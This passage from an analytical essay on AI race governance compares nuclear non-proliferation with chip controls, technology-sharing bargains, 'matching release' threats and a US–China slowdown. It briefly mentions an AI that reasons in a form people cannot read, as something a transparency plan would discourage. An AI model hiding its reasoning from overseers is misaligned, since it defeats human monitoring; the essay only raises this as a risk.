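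These findings can all be true. To use invented numbers, if 30 countries could build a weapon without civilian help and 40 percent of them did, there would be 12 nuclear powers. If 40 countries could build one with the treaty and civilian help, but only 10 percent did, there would be four. The help spreads the ability to build weapons, but the treaty can more than offset this by giving countries a reason not to build them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a continuing robust debate about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

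In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, says Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, but insisted that it would never build one. Grossi doesn't endorse American and Israeli claims that Iran was about to build one. He concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries, but considers it a rare source of stability.

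### What an AI leader could offer

Advanced chips may be the closest AI equivalent of nuclear material, because governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that don't join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract countries not at the forefront.

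Such offers are worth less if countries can get similar technology without promising anything. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI when the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. A matching release would weaken a bargain in the same way, because the leader can't use technology as a reward once everyone has it.

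China may also refuse the role of laggard, which in the model means accepting that the leader will reach the breakthrough first. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A bargain between the two countries would probably have to limit both, as Gan's pause does.

The United States and China are still far from such an agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side explained how this would work.

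### Reward and punishment compared

| | Matching release | Technology-sharing bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the technology | Everyone | The laggard, and anyone it passes the technology to |
| What they receive | An equivalent of the rival's new capability | Older discoveries that the leader has already tested |
| Whether the giver can reverse it | No | It can stop sharing, but can't take back what it has shared |
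| What someone must verify | That the rival has reached the capability | That the laggard isn't doing forbidden research and the leader is sharing what it owes |
| If the scheme works | The rival doesn't build the capability | The leader builds it with less competition |
| If the scheme fails | Everyone has the capability, or the matcher breaks its promise | The race resumes, and the laggard keeps what it received |

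A failed bargain does less damage than a failed promise of matching release, because the most dangerous technology has not become public. The laggard's threat to resume racing is also easier to believe, because it wants to win. A developer that has promised matching release has to release something that it may consider too dangerous.

But a successful bargain achieves less, since the leader still builds the technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban on some research may be better for humanity for the most dangerous technologies. The bargain also restrains whoever is behind, while a matcher tries to deter whoever would reach the capability first.

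What the leader shares also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard with low capability will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing enough to close the gap could therefore add a second reckless user.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes sharing research with everyone as part of a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. In its *ai 2040 transparency plan*, AI developers publish almost all their algorithms and code immediately, while the weights stay in secure data centers. A company would then have little reason to develop, for example, an AI that reasons in a form people can't read, because its competitors would immediately gain the same advantage. Like matching release, this removes exclusive profit, but it doesn't give everyone a working model.

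The published algorithms would still help secret projects. The group very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed facilities. It accepts this leakage because it worries more about poor regulation, which outside experts could help to correct if they could see the research. It expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

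Stafford and Trager also suggest that a charity or another outsider could influence a race by offering to help the safest competitor if another one races recklessly. An outsider may find it hard to threaten anything dangerous, but the threat of helping a rival might be enough, just as lobbyists can influence a politician by being ready to fund an opponent. A matcher could adapt this idea by giving its equivalent to one careful developer instead of publishing it. The reckless developer would then face a competitor, but would probably lose less income than if the equivalent were free.

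### Threatening release only if the bargain breaks down

A mixed design would begin with a technology-sharing bargain, and the laggard could threaten to publish the discoveries it had already received if the leader broke the bargain. In the earlier example, the leader gains 10 by keeping new discoveries to itself. If it would lose 6 from having the old ones published, it gains only 4 by breaking the bargain. The leader then keeps sharing as long as the laggard's chance of winning a race is above 4 percent, rather than 10 percent, so the bargain can survive a wider gap between them.

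This threat is easier to believe than a threat to release a dangerous capability, because the discoveries are older and the leader has already tested them. But publication would also help states that had made no promises, and a leader worried about this might share less from the start.

An unconditional promise to match the breakthrough would reduce the prize even if both sides kept their word. If it cut the value of winning from 100 to 50, the bargain would hold only if the laggard's chance of winning was between 20 and 40 percent. A laggard close behind would become more willing to stay out, but a leader far ahead would become less willing to share.

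Release is less useful for punishing a laggard that cheats, because the leader would usually have to publish its own technology and give up its lead. The leader would do better to stop sharing and resume racing.

The mixed design also has to allow for bargains that fail by accident. The leader that owed a discovery every five months had an 11 percent chance of missing the second date through bad luck. If a missed transfer automatically triggered the release of a dangerous capability that does 40 units of harm, bad luck would add about 4 units to the expected harm. The parties would need time to investigate and a milder penalty to use before release.

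Goldstein and Salib propose a different threat. They want the United States to be prepared to "throttle" China, and to offer to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual agreement to slow AI. A government could, for example, limit a competitor's access to advanced chips. It could tighten the limits gradually and lift them if the other side complied or turned out to be innocent, neither of which is possible after a release.
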